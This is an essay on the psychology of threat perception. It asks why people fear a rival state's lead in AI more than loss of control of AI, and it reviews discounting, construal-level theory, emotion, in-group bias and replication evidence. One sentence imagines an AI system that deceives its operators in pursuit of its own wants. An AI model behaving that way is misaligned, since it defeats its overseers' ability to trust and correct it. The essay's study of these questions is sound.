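# Why people are moved more by threats from rivals than by distant, abstract risks

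## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) centers on two fears. One is that a rival state will take the lead in AI within a few years; Americans who say this usually mean China. The other is that people will lose the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems, at a date nobody knows. Many writers on psychology and politics would expect the first fear to move people more, even if the second danger is larger. They think people respond strongly to a rival threat (a possible harm or loss from an identifiable competitor, such as another state, group or firm) and weakly to a long-run risk (a later, uncertain harm that no identifiable opponent intends).

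The idea is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s, several academics used it to explain why the United States spent so much on terrorism and so little on climate change. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert did so in a newspaper essay, and the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) made a similar comparison in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*. In *The tragedy of cognition*, Johnson and Levin (2009) argued that human brains evolved to react to dangers close at hand. Campaigners now make a similar argument about AI. In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, describes the danger as hard to believe and hard to act on. That covers only half of the claim, because it doesn't show that a rival would be better at getting people's attention.

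### Gilbert's four features

Gilbert's essay ran in the Los Angeles Times on July 2, 2006, and he reprinted it the same day in a blog post, Random House's *It’s The End Of The World As We Know It And I Feel Fine* (2006). An editor had asked him why, if global warming was as bad as Al Gore said, people were not more upset about it. He answered that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, and that terrorism has all of them while global warming has none:

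1. Somebody intends the harm. People watch closely what other people want and plan, and global warming, as Gilbert put it, "lacks a mustache".
2. The threat offends moral feeling. Insult and disgust push people to act, and no society has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry.
3. The harm is imminent. People duck a baseball within milliseconds, but they are much worse at avoiding things that will hit them in thirty years.
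4. The change is sudden. Los Angeles drivers put up with traffic that thickened over decades and would have rioted, Gilbert thought, had it thickened in a day.

Gilbert presented this as an argument, not a finding. He wrote that he might never have consciously considered the question before the editor called, and that the answers then came quickly. He supported the argument mostly with comparisons, which vary in quality. For example, he observed that Americans worry more about anthrax than about influenza, although anthrax kills almost nobody in a year and influenza kills a quarter to half a million people. Intention is one difference between the two, but influenza is also more familiar. Weber (2006) notes in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, a review of research on how people judge danger, that familiarity with a hazard makes it seem less risky. The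 anthrax example therefore cannot show whether intention or familiarity explains the difference in worry.

His thought experiment about airplanes is cleaner because it removes the attackers but keeps the damage the same. He wrote that if lightning had brought two planes down on a New York skyscraper, few people could name the date, but this is a guess about something that never happened.

Thirteen years later, in *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*, Chang (2019) interviewed Gilbert about the same list for US public radio. By then the list had been shortened to four words: intention, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. Gilbert told her that if the current effects of climate change were a plot by the Iranians, Americans would be dropping nuclear bombs. That may be true, but the imagined plot adds a hostile nation and an obvious target for retaliation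 as well as an intention.

Rivalry is not on Gilbert's list, and it differs from intent to harm. An arsonist intends harm without belonging to a rival group, and a company can take a competitor's customers without wishing anyone ill. Similarly, a state racing to lead in AI may want to win without planning to hurt anyone. Its lead would also build up over months or years, so the threat would rate low on suddenness and only moderate on imminence. Taken literally, Gilbert's list does not support a confident prediction that Americans fear Chinese AI more than uncontrolled AI.

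### One comparison, seven differences

Terrorism and climate change differ in nearly every respect that could affect how people react. The two AI threats do too, though less clearly. The table compares all four threats, and "disputed" marks cells where informed people could reasonably disagree.

| Threat | Timing | Certainty | Intending agent | Rival group | Vivid precedent | Clear remedy | Who pays |
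|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack | Any day, without warning | Some attack likely; place and date unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes: September 11, 2001 | Disputed: guards and armies are familiar, their effect less certain | Taxpayers and travellers, now |
| Rival lead in AI | Disputed: perhaps a few years | Disputed | Disputed: the rival means to win, perhaps not to harm | Yes | Disputed: the Cold War races are the nearest | Disputed: build faster, or hold the rival back | Taxpayers and investors, now |
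| Climate change | Disputed: under way, with the worst decades off | Further warming very likely; local damage less certain | Disputed: a by-product, though some people name culprits | Disputed: none, though states blame each other | Disputed: storms and floods, whose link to warming people contest | Cut emissions, which needs many states to agree | People now, largely for the benefit of later generations |
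| Loss of control of AI | Unknown | Disputed | Disputed: the AI system itself, or nobody | Disputed: none, unless people see machines as a group | Disputed: mostly films | Disputed: slow down, or solve the technical problem first | AI companies and their customers, now, if development slows |

The bottom row has the most interesting disputes. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue nearly the reverse of the usual view. They think people find hostile AI gripping and climate change dull, and so may worry too much about AI at the expense of climate change. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, a quality that leads people to treat someone as having exceptional powers, and apply it to dangers. Their prime example is Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films. If they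 are right, loss of control already has a villain and a vivid, though fictional, precedent. They leave open how much of the recent worry about AI comes from films and how much from actual progress in the technology.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply the same categories differently. They consider an AI takeover abstract and without precedent in human experience, and think the Skynet films add to the problem by leaving audiences with the impression that it belongs with superhero villains. They point out that people rarely search the internet for "AI extinction". Most of these researchers work for advocacy organisations looking for a message that mobilises the public. Low search traffic is only a rough sign of low concern, but it is a measurement, and the Skynet argument has none to support it.

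People also disagree about whether climate change has a villain. After Gilbert's essay appeared, the Los Angeles Times printed letters under the heading *We are the villain*, and one reader insisted that global warming does have one. Gilbert agreed with Chang that the activist Greta Thunberg had been effective in accusing older people of wronging the young. But Sunstein argued in a column carried by Claims Journal that outrage is awkward to sustain because the people who would have to solve the problem may also be the ones causing it.

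Even relabeling a danger can move it from one cell to another. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Weber (2020) describes a study in which one of her doctoral students had people rate a range of hazards. Climate change scored far below average on dread, while the kinds of extreme weather and natural disasters it makes worse scored high.

In another letter, Tannenhaus objected that Europeans, who presumably have the same evolved brains as Americans, were paying more than twice as much for gasoline, driving less and buying efficient cars. Fuel prices have causes other than climate policy, which weakens the example, but the reasoning is good because a trait that all humans share cannot by itself explain why countries differ.

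Suppose a poll finds more alarm about a Chinese lead in AI than about loss of control. Any of the factors in the table's columns could explain the difference. To test whether rivalry matters, a researcher has to vary it and hold the other factors constant, for instance by attributing the same power grid failure, with the same damage and date, to either a foreign state or a malfunctioning AI system. Even this test is imperfect, because the foreign state also gives readers someone to retaliate against.

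Researchers can test whether people react more to rivals by studying their behaviour. The claim that people thereby neglect a "larger" danger is harder to test, because it depends on how large each danger is. Gilbert said that flooding in lower Manhattan was likelier than another shoe bomb. Nobody has estimated the odds of the two AI threats in a way that both sides would accept, so a strong reaction to a rival is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

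### Five meanings of "moved"

Researchers who say that a threat moves people may mean that people judge it likely, worry about it, rank it high among the country's problems, support a policy against it at a stated cost, or act on it. Writers often use the word "concern" while shifting between these meanings.

People's worry about a risk can easily diverge from how likely they think it is. Weber gives the example of phobias, in which people know their avoidance is pointless but cannot stop. She also cites a finding that reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports of the same illness under its scientific name. On AI, Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that the public considers catastrophe unlikely, alongside polls in which around 60% say they are concerned about loss of control. These answers are consistent, because it is sensible to worry about a small chance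 of an enormous loss.

An issue can fall in a ranking of concerns even as worry about it grows, if worry about another issue grows faster. The same researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the problems people considered important. An analyst would call the public worried about AI if they saw only the 60% figure, but indifferent if they saw only the ranking.

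Support for a policy also need not match how highly people rank the problem. Johnson and Levin collected American figures from around the turn of the millennium. Over 90% of people knew of global warming and strong majorities favoured policies to limit it, yet only about a third found it personally concerning, and the environment ranked 16th among the country's problems. People can endorse a policy in a survey without paying for it, so the cost stated in the question matters a lot. People can also fear a danger but oppose a policy to address it because they think the policy will fail or cost too much. Opinion of a policy can change without any news about the danger. Weber mentions a carbon tax in British Columbia and a smoking ban in New York City, both unpopular at first and popular within a year or two of taking effect.

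Weber suggests that worry may be necessary for action but is not sufficient. Her main evidence is what she calls the single-action bias. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change how they farmed, change how they priced their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. She thinks the first step reduces the worry, and with it the motive to take a second. In a later study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation) and less likely to have signed up for crop insurance (−0.47). That fits her account, though a farmer with good storage may need less insurance. Action also depends on opportunity, since a voter who worries about AI can do much less about it than an official with a budget.

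### How to read the experiments

Random assignment means that chance decides which participants read which version of a message. If a coin toss decides who reads about a rival's lead and who reads about loss of control, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and temperament. A difference in their answers that is too big to be luck must then come from the texts. But if the texts differ in several ways, random assignment can't show which of those differences caused the effect.

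Preregistration means that researchers put their hypothesis and planned analysis on public record before they see the data. If a researcher tests all five outcomes, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95⁵). The researcher can then write the paper about that outcome. If the main outcome had been preregistered, readers would notice that it had been switched.

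Effect size d expresses the difference between two groups in a unit that works for any scale:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If people rate their worry from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, a message that raises the average by half a point has d = 0.2, a real effect but one too small to notice in conversation. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who read the message are more worried than the other group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who read the message is the more worried of the two about 56% of the time.

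A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated an effect. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. With 100 people in each group, an observed d of 0.2 has an interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.48, which includes both no effect and a fairly substantial one. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.11 to 0.29.

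Experiments can show that a particular change in a description changes people's answers, but not that the effect lasts or holds up once people hear opposing arguments. Real events show what people do when both the danger and the sacrifices needed to respond to it are real, but nobody can repeat an attack without the attackers for comparison. Surveys with good sampling can show how many people in a country hold a view at a given time, but not why they hold it, and a change of wording can shift the numbers. The decision records of governments and companies show what leaders chose and how they justified it, but not whether their stated reasons were their real ones.

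## Theories of why a near rival should matter more

Psychologists, economists and political scientists have proposed at least five reasons why people might react more strongly to a rival threat than to a long-run risk. All five could be true together, but they attribute the reaction to different causes, so they lead to different advice. If people neglect loss of control of AI because they expect it decades from now, good evidence that it could happen in five years should alarm them as much as news of a Chinese lead would. If they neglect it because no competitor stands to gain from it, the same evidence will affect them much less.

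### Temporal discounting

Temporal discounting means giving a gain or a loss less weight the later it comes. A person guesses when each harm would arrive, shrinks it according to the delay, and deals first with whichever harm still looks bigger. Economists usually describe the shrinking with a formula that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, in which each year of delay takes off the same proportion:

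weight today = size of harm / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here t is the delay in years and r is the discount rate. At 5% a year, a harm of 1,000 in 50 years weighs about 87 today, less than a harm of 100 now. At 1% it weighs about 608, far more than the immediate harm. The two weigh the same at a rate of about 4.7%. The rate matters much less over short periods. At 5%, a harm of 1,000 that is five years away still weighs about 784.

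People in experiments rarely discount at a constant rate. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the research, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) describe a study in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. Those answers imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so people became more patient as the delay grew. A hyperbolic formula fits such answers better:

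weight today = size of harm / (1 + αt)

α sets how steep the discounting is. If α is 0.05, both formulas take about 5% off in the first year, but the harm of 1,000 in 50 years weighs about 286 under the hyperbolic formula and 87 under the other. Hyperbolic discounting is thus gentler over long periods, but it makes preferences change as the date approaches. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. A government that discounted this way might sincerely plan to accept a costly safety rule in ten years, then prefer to postpone it again when the time came.

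Researchers disagree about how well the hyperbolic formula describes long delays. When Frederick and colleagues set aside studies with delays of a year or less, the remaining studies showed no further fall in the discount rate as the delay grew. Daniel Read found that people discounted a two-year wait more in total when asked about it in three parts than when asked about it as a whole, but they discounted each part at about the same rate. Some of the apparent impatience over short delays may therefore come from how researchers ask the question.

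Two other findings from the same review weaken discounting as an explanation for why people neglect catastrophes. People discount losses less than gains, and in many studies a substantial share would rather suffer a loss at once than wait for it. People also discount large amounts less than small ones. Thaler's respondents wanted $60 in a year to give up $15 now, a rate of 139%, but only $4,000 to give up $3,000, a rate of 29%. A catastrophe is a very large loss, so rates measured on small rewards probably exaggerate how much people discount it, though even $4,000 is far smaller than the losses in a catastrophe.

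Discounting a harm expected in 50 years can be reasonable, because it may never happen or someone may find a remedy first. But anyone who has already multiplied the harm by its probability should not discount it again for uncertainty. Economic growth is another reason to discount, since losing a given sum will hurt people less if they are richer by then. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney (2017) considers this argument alongside "pure time preference", which means caring less about a harm only because it comes later. He concludes that both fit climate policy badly because of its long time horizons and unusual uncertainties. The growth argument is even less suitable for dangers that could end economic growth.

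The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different defence, arguing that it can't be irrational for a person to care somewhat less about their later self, who may share few of their present hopes and ideals. Because this argument concerns a person's own future, it gives a government no obvious reason to discount the welfare of people who are not yet born. It is also a claim about what is rational, and it doesn't seem to explain how people behave, since the one study that Frederick and colleagues found on the question showed no link between people's discount rates and how much they expected to change.

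Experts on discounting recommend rates low enough that a large distant harm can still outweigh a small near one. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 of them for *Discounting Disentangled*, and more than three-quarters found a rate of 2% acceptable for public projects. For pure time preference alone, the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). At 2%, the harm of 1,000 in 50 years weighs about 372, compared with 100 for the harm now. A person who still puts the smaller harm first either discounts faster than most of these experts would recommend or doubts that the larger harm will happen.

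If discounting explains the difference between the two AI fears, concern should rise steadily as the expected date nears, even if nothing else about the danger changes. The cause of the harm should make no difference. People should worry as little about a Chinese lead expected in 2070 as about loss of control expected in 2070, and discounting should give someone who expects both within five years no reason to fear one more than the other.

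### Near and far thinking

Construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, is also about distance, but time is only one of the kinds it covers. An event can also be distant in where it happens, whom it affects and how likely it is. *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts* summarises the theory's central claim that people think about close events in concrete, practical terms and about more distant events in increasingly abstract terms.

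According to *Regulating Emotional Responses to Climate Change*, people who think abstractly are more open to the influence of their general values and attitudes when they make judgments. People who think about an event abstractly also tend to picture it as farther away than it is. Writers often describe loss of control in abstract terms such as "misaligned goals", which could make it seem remote to readers whatever date the writer gives.

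Discounting reduces the weight of a distant harm, whereas construal-level theory predicts that people will judge it on different grounds from a near one. *Climate change risk perception in the USA and alignment with sustainable travel* describes experiments by Brügger, Morton and Dessai that fit this prediction. They asked British students about climate change either in the United Kingdom or in the wider world. Fear was the stronger factor in the students' decisions when the question was about the UK, and scepticism was stronger when it was about the world. If the theory is right, general attitudes, such as trust in technology, should predict people's views of a distant AI danger better than their views of a close one. This should hold whether the danger is remote in time, space or likelihood.

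The economist Robin Hanson popularised these ideas as "near" and "far" thinking on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and proposed a reason why minds might work in two modes. Near thinking has to be practical because it guides decisions with real consequences for the person making them. Far thinking has few immediate consequences for the thinker, and Hanson argues that people use it largely to make a good impression, by endorsing noble principles that they won't have to act on soon. On his account, a person can sincerely tell a pollster that humanity should take great care with AI and then do nothing about it. That would explain a gap between stated concern and action, but a lack of opportunity to act would explain it too.

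Construal-level theory has trouble explaining fear of rivals. It treats people unlike oneself as socially distant, and Beijing is about 11,000 kilometres from Washington. A Chinese lead in AI is therefore far from Americans on two of the theory's four kinds of distance, social and spatial, while a system built in California and installed on an American's own phone is near. A supporter can reply that distance to the victims matters more than distance to the culprit, but loss of control would have American victims too, so the theory would still not explain why a rival is feared more.

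Earlier research on climate action had mostly looked at distance and not abstraction, so Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) set out to measure both in *Climate Change From a Distance*. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* reports little evidence that making climate change seem closer, as people advise based on the theory, is enough on its own to get people to act.

### Feeling and memory

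The affect heuristic means judging how risky something is by how it makes one feel, and the availability heuristic means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The two often work together. News coverage of an attack leaves people with an image that they recall as soon as someone asks about the danger, and the feeling that comes with it settles their judgment before they think about the odds.

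Some hazards produce more feeling than others. From the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how familiar and controllable they were. The ratings clustered into two dimensions: "dread", which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, and "unknown risk", which is high for those that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. *Credible Threat*, which compared views of the coronavirus pandemic and climate change, found two similar dimensions, one combining threat and dread and the other reflecting knowledge of the risk. For both dangers, people who perceived more threat were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it.

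Loss of control of AI ought to be frightening on Slovic's dimensions, because it is uncontrollable by definition, possibly catastrophic, new, and poorly understood even by specialists. A rival's lead is more like older contests between states, which people know and have survived. So this part of the theory points against the popular claim that a near rival moves people more, unless people can't picture loss of control well enough to dread it. Something similar may explain why climate change scored low on dread in the study by Weber's student.

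Weber's distinction between experienced and described risk suggests why a near rival should matter more than an abstract risk. People can learn about a danger by living with it or by reading statistics, and Weber argues that experience convinces them far more, even when the statistics are better evidence. This matters most for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a person has about a 74% chance of living through 30 years without one. Someone who relies on experience will probably treat the risk as zero until the disaster strikes, and may then overestimate it for a while. Weber adds that beliefs can also shape what people take from experience, because they notice what confirms the beliefs of their own group and overlook the rest.

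Johnson and Levin give several examples of direct experience changing people's attitudes to danger. Californians became less over-optimistic about earthquakes after living through one. In the early Cold War, seeing nuclear tests in person strengthened people's aversion to war. News coverage can partly substitute for being there. Allan Mazur compared several countries and found that people saw more environmental danger where the press reported more on it. This is a correlation, though, and editors may print more about what already worries their readers.

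"Feeling" covers several emotions, and their effects differ. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* found that worry was the strongest predictor of support for American climate policies. Fear did not predict support once the researchers took the other emotions into account. People may also worry less than their beliefs would suggest. In the four-country survey behind *Expected climate change consequences and their role in explaining individual risk judgments*, many people in both Germany and France expected climate change to have negative effects, but the Germans said they worried less.

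If feeling and memory explain the stronger reaction to rivals, concern should jump after a vivid, well-publicised incident and fade afterwards, even if the odds have not changed. Who caused the incident should matter only if it makes the incident more or less memorable. An AI accident involving no foreign state should then raise as much concern as an equally frightening foreign attack.

Another hypothesis, the finite pool of worry, is that people have limited emotional resources, so worry about one threat leaves less for another. Unlike the heuristics alone, it predicts that a vivid story about a rival should reduce worry about an unrelated danger that the story never mentions. But *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* also considers the opposite possibility, that worry spreads from one danger to others. It adds that a person in a crisis may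 deliberately put slower dangers aside because that is sensible, not because they are emotionally exhausted. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence for a finite pool mixed. Even if the pool exists, the hypothesis doesn't predict which danger will take the largest share, so it can explain why a rival crowds out other concerns only if something else explains why people worry about the rival first.

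### Evolved alertness to hostile agents

Gilbert argued that people react most to harm that somebody intends. The usual explanation is evolutionary. An attacker, unlike a storm, can choose a moment when the victim is unprepared and can adapt to the victim's defences. An early human who missed an ambush could die, while a false alarm wasted a few minutes. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is best to treat as hostile anything with more than about a 1% chance of being so. People who were quick to suspect enemies would have left more descendants, who would now apply the same suspicion to foreign governments.

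Johnson and Levin make a broader evolutionary argument that does not depend on a special alertness to enemies. They say that human senses and brains evolved to deal with threats in the immediate surroundings, and that people react fully only to what they can see, hear or touch. Greenhouse gases are effectively invisible, and the damage comes long after the emissions, so people never get the warning signals. Johnson and Levin also point to biases in judgment, five of which they discuss in detail.

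Two of the five biases apply to rivals. The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character or intentions and one's own by circumstances. In-group bias is the tendency to favour one's own group and think badly of others, and it appears even when an experimenter forms the groups at random. The paper gives the example of Americans who pointed out that China emitted more carbon dioxide in total, although the average American was then responsible for about four times as much as the average Chinese person. Someone with both biases would see a rival's new data centres as a plan to dominate and their own country's as a necessary response.

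The other three biases help explain why people do little about a danger they have heard of. Positive illusions lead people to overestimate their safety and control. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, leads them to reject forecasts that clash with the safe life they see around them. Prospect theory describes how people become willing to gamble when all their options look like losses, so they may do nothing and risk a disaster later rather than accept a large loss now.

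Organisations and politics also make the neglect worse. Bureaucracies protect their routines, and Johnson and Levin note that Cold War habits still shaped American intelligence agencies before September 11, even though the danger from terrorist networks had long been evident. Politicians gain little from dealing with a threat that is at least four years away. These pressures could lead states to pay more attention to rivals even if evolution played no part. States already have armies, spy agencies and export controls that they built in response to earlier rivals, so they have far more budgets and officials for dealing with a new rival than for dealing with loss of control of AI.

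Johnson and Levin's best counterexample to human indifference is Tuvalu, a country of low coral atolls in the Pacific. In 2003 its prime minister told the United Nations that his people lived in constant fear of climate change and compared sea-level rise to a slow form of terrorism. Tuvalu's people faced no enemy in the ordinary sense, but the danger was local and serious. The example supports the part of Johnson and Levin's argument about nearness and counts against the idea that people need a villain before they worry.

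Only the alertness theory predicts that, if two harms are equally large, likely, close and vivid, people will react more to the one that somebody intends. This should be true in every society, even when the attacker belongs to no rival group. The prediction is less clear for AI, because it depends on whether people see an AI system as an agent. The theory predicts indifference if they picture software failing, but alarm if they picture a machine that deceives its operators because it wants something. In the second case, a foreign rival should no longer alarm them more than AI does.

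### Groups, status and enemies

Realistic conflict theory holds that groups become hostile when they compete for something that only one can have. Each group comes to see the other as a threat, and its members grow more loyal to their own side and support leaders who promise to win. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif became the theory's best-known advocate after he set two groups of boys against each other at an Oklahoma summer camp in 1954. He found that the hostility fell when both groups had to solve a shared problem, such as a failed water supply. The theory therefore allows for rivals to act on a common danger. If both believed in the danger of losing control of AI, for example, they might cooperate against it.

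A threat can also be useful to a group. *Does America Need an Enemy?* (2016), an essay from the think tank Foreign Policy Research Institute, argued that an outside threat can unite a diverse population and strengthen national identity, and that Americans were quarrelling partly because they lacked one. The essay did not test this claim, but if it is right, politicians who want unity have a reason to talk about rivals rather than shared dangers.

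Competition need not involve hatred. Political scientists use the term relative gains for how much one side gains compared with its rival. In 1988 Joseph Grieco proposed a simple way to write down a state's concern with them:

value to us = our change − k × (rival's change − our change)

The number k measures how much a state cares about the gap. Suppose loss of control would leave both countries worse off by 100. The gap is zero, so the value is −100 whatever k is. Suppose also that if a rival took the lead, we would lose 20 and the rival would gain 30, a gap of 50. With k at zero, the value of the rival's lead is −20, and the shared disaster is five times as bad. Once k passes 1.6, the rival's lead becomes the worse outcome, and with k at 2 its value is −120. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a leader could knowingly give priority to preventing the smaller loss without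 any error about dates or probabilities. A leader might even have good reasons for a high k, because falling behind now may lead to larger losses later.

If people care about relative gains, they should object more to the same loss when a rival profits from it, even if the rival didn't cause it or mean any harm. For example, a competitor who happens to benefit from an accidental fire should provoke more of this reaction than an arsonist with no rival group behind him.

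The anthropologist Ernest Becker suggested in 1969 that people may also look for enemies to feel more in control of their lives. According to Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy*, the reasoning is that a single strong enemy is less frightening than the thought that one's well-being depends on forces beyond one's control, because an enemy can be understood and perhaps beaten. Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010) reported four studies of the idea in *An Existential Function of Enemyship*. In the first, people who generally felt little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal enemy after being reminded of outside hazards. In another, threatening people's sense of control over such hazards strengthened their belief that a political enemy was conspiring. The effect was especially likely when society seemed disordered. People who felt a loss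 of control saw less outside risk and felt more in control after thinking about an enemy whose power was unclear.

Later evidence is weaker for a related claim, that people who feel less in control are more likely to believe in conspiracies. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It found that experiments on reducing people's sense of control had only a small effect on belief in specific conspiracies and none on conspiracy thinking in general. People who feel powerless can also cope in other ways. *Striving for group agency* reports three studies in which a threat to personal control made people more attracted to groups that seemed united and able to act. A nation racing to lead in AI could be one such group, and joining its effort might comfort people whether or not they believed its enemy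 was powerful.

If Sullivan and colleagues are right, anxiety about uncontrollable AI makes people exaggerate the power of a foreign rival, and concentrating on the rival then reduces their anxiety about AI. Unlike the other explanations, including the finite pool of worry, this one predicts that fear of China will rise after news that engineers can't control their own systems, even if China has done nothing new.

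### The case against "human nature"

Popular writing presents several of these explanations as facts about the human brain. In *Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change*, Atkinson and Jacquet (2021) argue that this is a mistake. They collected at least 25 supposed psychological barriers to climate action, including most of those above, from about two decades of articles, and made four objections to using the barriers as explanations.

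Their strongest objection is that people differ too much. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 59% of Americans called climate change a major threat to their country, compared with 38% of Israelis, 86% of South Koreans and 90% of Greeks. More Americans named the terrorist group ISIS (62%) and cyberattacks from other countries (74%), as Gilbert would expect, but in most of the countries surveyed, climate change came first. Within the United States, 68% of Democrats but only 20% of Republicans considered climate change a very serious threat in 2015. Much of the research on barriers comes from the United States, so scholars may have mistaken an American pattern for a universal one.

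The survey figures measure stated concern, not willingness to pay, and the American gap between ISIS and climate change is only three points, too small to support much of a theory either way. Still, the results from other countries seriously weaken the claim that people everywhere care more about terrorists than about slow, impersonal dangers.

Atkinson and Jacquet also think that writers move too quickly from a bias found in the laboratory to a political conclusion, because the same tendency can help or hinder action. Uncertainty makes some people complacent and others cautious, and the wish to conform can slow change in one community and speed it up in another. They add that many people care intensely about things they cannot see or touch, as in religion, so invisibility alone can't explain indifference. This objection is strongest where the theories are vague, because a writer with 25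 barriers to choose from can find one to explain almost any result after the fact.

A third objection is that talk of brains directs attention to households and away from powerful institutions. Santa Fe Institute describes, with some approval, a campaign in a San Diego suburb that showed homeowners how much energy they and their neighbours used, and used small-group psychology to change their behaviour. But Atkinson and Jacquet cite a review in which attempts to change home energy use saved just 1% to 3% on average. They would rather know why Lee Raymond increased ExxonMobil's opposition to climate policy when he ran the company, while John Browne of BP publicly accepted climate science, a difference that a general theory of human nature can't explain.

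Their last objection is that the idea may excuse inaction. For example, people are less willing to punish discrimination when they hear that it comes from automatic mental processes. This may be a good reason to be careful with headlines, but it isn't evidence against the theories.

Defenders can accept much of this. Johnson and Levin wrote that everyone is subject to the same biases but that they show up very differently in different people, partly because of education, occupation, ideology and experience. Half of the levels in their argument are organisations and politics, as Atkinson and Jacquet acknowledge. They also thought that leaders could design policies around the biases, because the biases are systematic. They noted that people plan ahead when they save, study or buy property, so they do not seem to have been arguing that humans are incapable of dealing with distant dangers.

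A better defence is that the theories predict a tendency, not a ranking of threats. People everywhere may like sweet food, even though sugar consumption varies enormously with price and custom. Similarly, people everywhere might be especially sensitive to hostile agents, but their countries differ in how many they face, what their newspapers print and what their parties say about the climate. So if Greeks rank climate change first, that need not contradict the theory.

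This reply preserves the theory but narrows what it can explain. The theory can no longer explain, by itself, why the United States in particular spent more on terrorism than on climate change. It must also predict that, with the danger, the date and the damage held constant, people in Athens and Seoul as well as Ohio should react more strongly when somebody means them harm. Evidence that they don't could prove the theory wrong. Atkinson and Jacquet's objection is much less damaging to discounting, availability or concern with relative gains, since none of these has to be innate or equally strong everywhere to influence what people fear.

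## Experiments on making a danger seem nearer

People who want the public to worry about a slow danger are often told to make it feel closer. Construal-level theory appears to support this advice. For the advice to work in the way the theory suggests, moving an event closer must make people think about it less abstractly, and thinking less abstractly must make them more willing to act. Psychologists have tested the link between distance and abstract thinking since 1998, mostly with everyday events that involve no danger. The link almost disappeared when 78 laboratories tested it again. The evidence on whether nearness makes people act comes mainly from research on climate change.

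### The early experiments

In 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 ordinary things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. On a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form, participants chose between a concrete description of how to do each activity ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract description of its purpose ("securing the house"). Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, a large effect (d = 0.92).

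Fujita and colleagues ran a similar experiment on physical distance in 2006. They told 68 students in New York to imagine they had moved to an apartment either just outside the city or just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. The students who imagined Los Angeles gave more abstract answers (d = 0.55). In another of the team's experiments, students watched a video they believed came from either their own Manhattan campus or the university's campus in Florence. Those who thought it came from Florence described it more abstractly.

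In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) pooled 125 experiments that had measured abstract thinking directly. The average effect was 0.475, on a scale nearly identical to d. It was about the same for time, space, social distance and likelihood, as expected from the theory. The effects found by Liberman and Trope's present and former colleagues were no larger than those from laboratories with no ties to the pair, and the effects had not shrunk over the years.

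Small studies can produce a record like this even when the true effect is tiny. With 16 people in each group, as in the 1998 experiment, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.72 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is about 0.48 with 34 in each group, as in the New York study. If journals mostly print significant results, most published studies of this size will report large effects, whatever the true size.

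Soderberg and colleagues looked for signs of this problem. The results of small studies scatter widely around the true effect, so a complete collection should contain about as many small studies below it as above it. Their collection had too few low results, and a method called trim and fill estimated that 39 were missing. Adding stand-ins for them reduced the average effect to 0.299.

They did not accept the lower figure as the true one. They argued that the lopsidedness could reflect real differences between the experiments, and that imprecise questionnaires would make any true effect look smaller than it was. They also calculated that it would take 15,202 further studies averaging no effect to make the overall result statistically insignificant. But if researchers had published their positive results and left the negative ones unpublished, the missing studies would average less than zero,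 and far fewer of them would be enough.

### The 2026 replication

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The participants' median age was 20, and 69% were women. The organisers wrote and registered the code for their main analysis before collecting any data.

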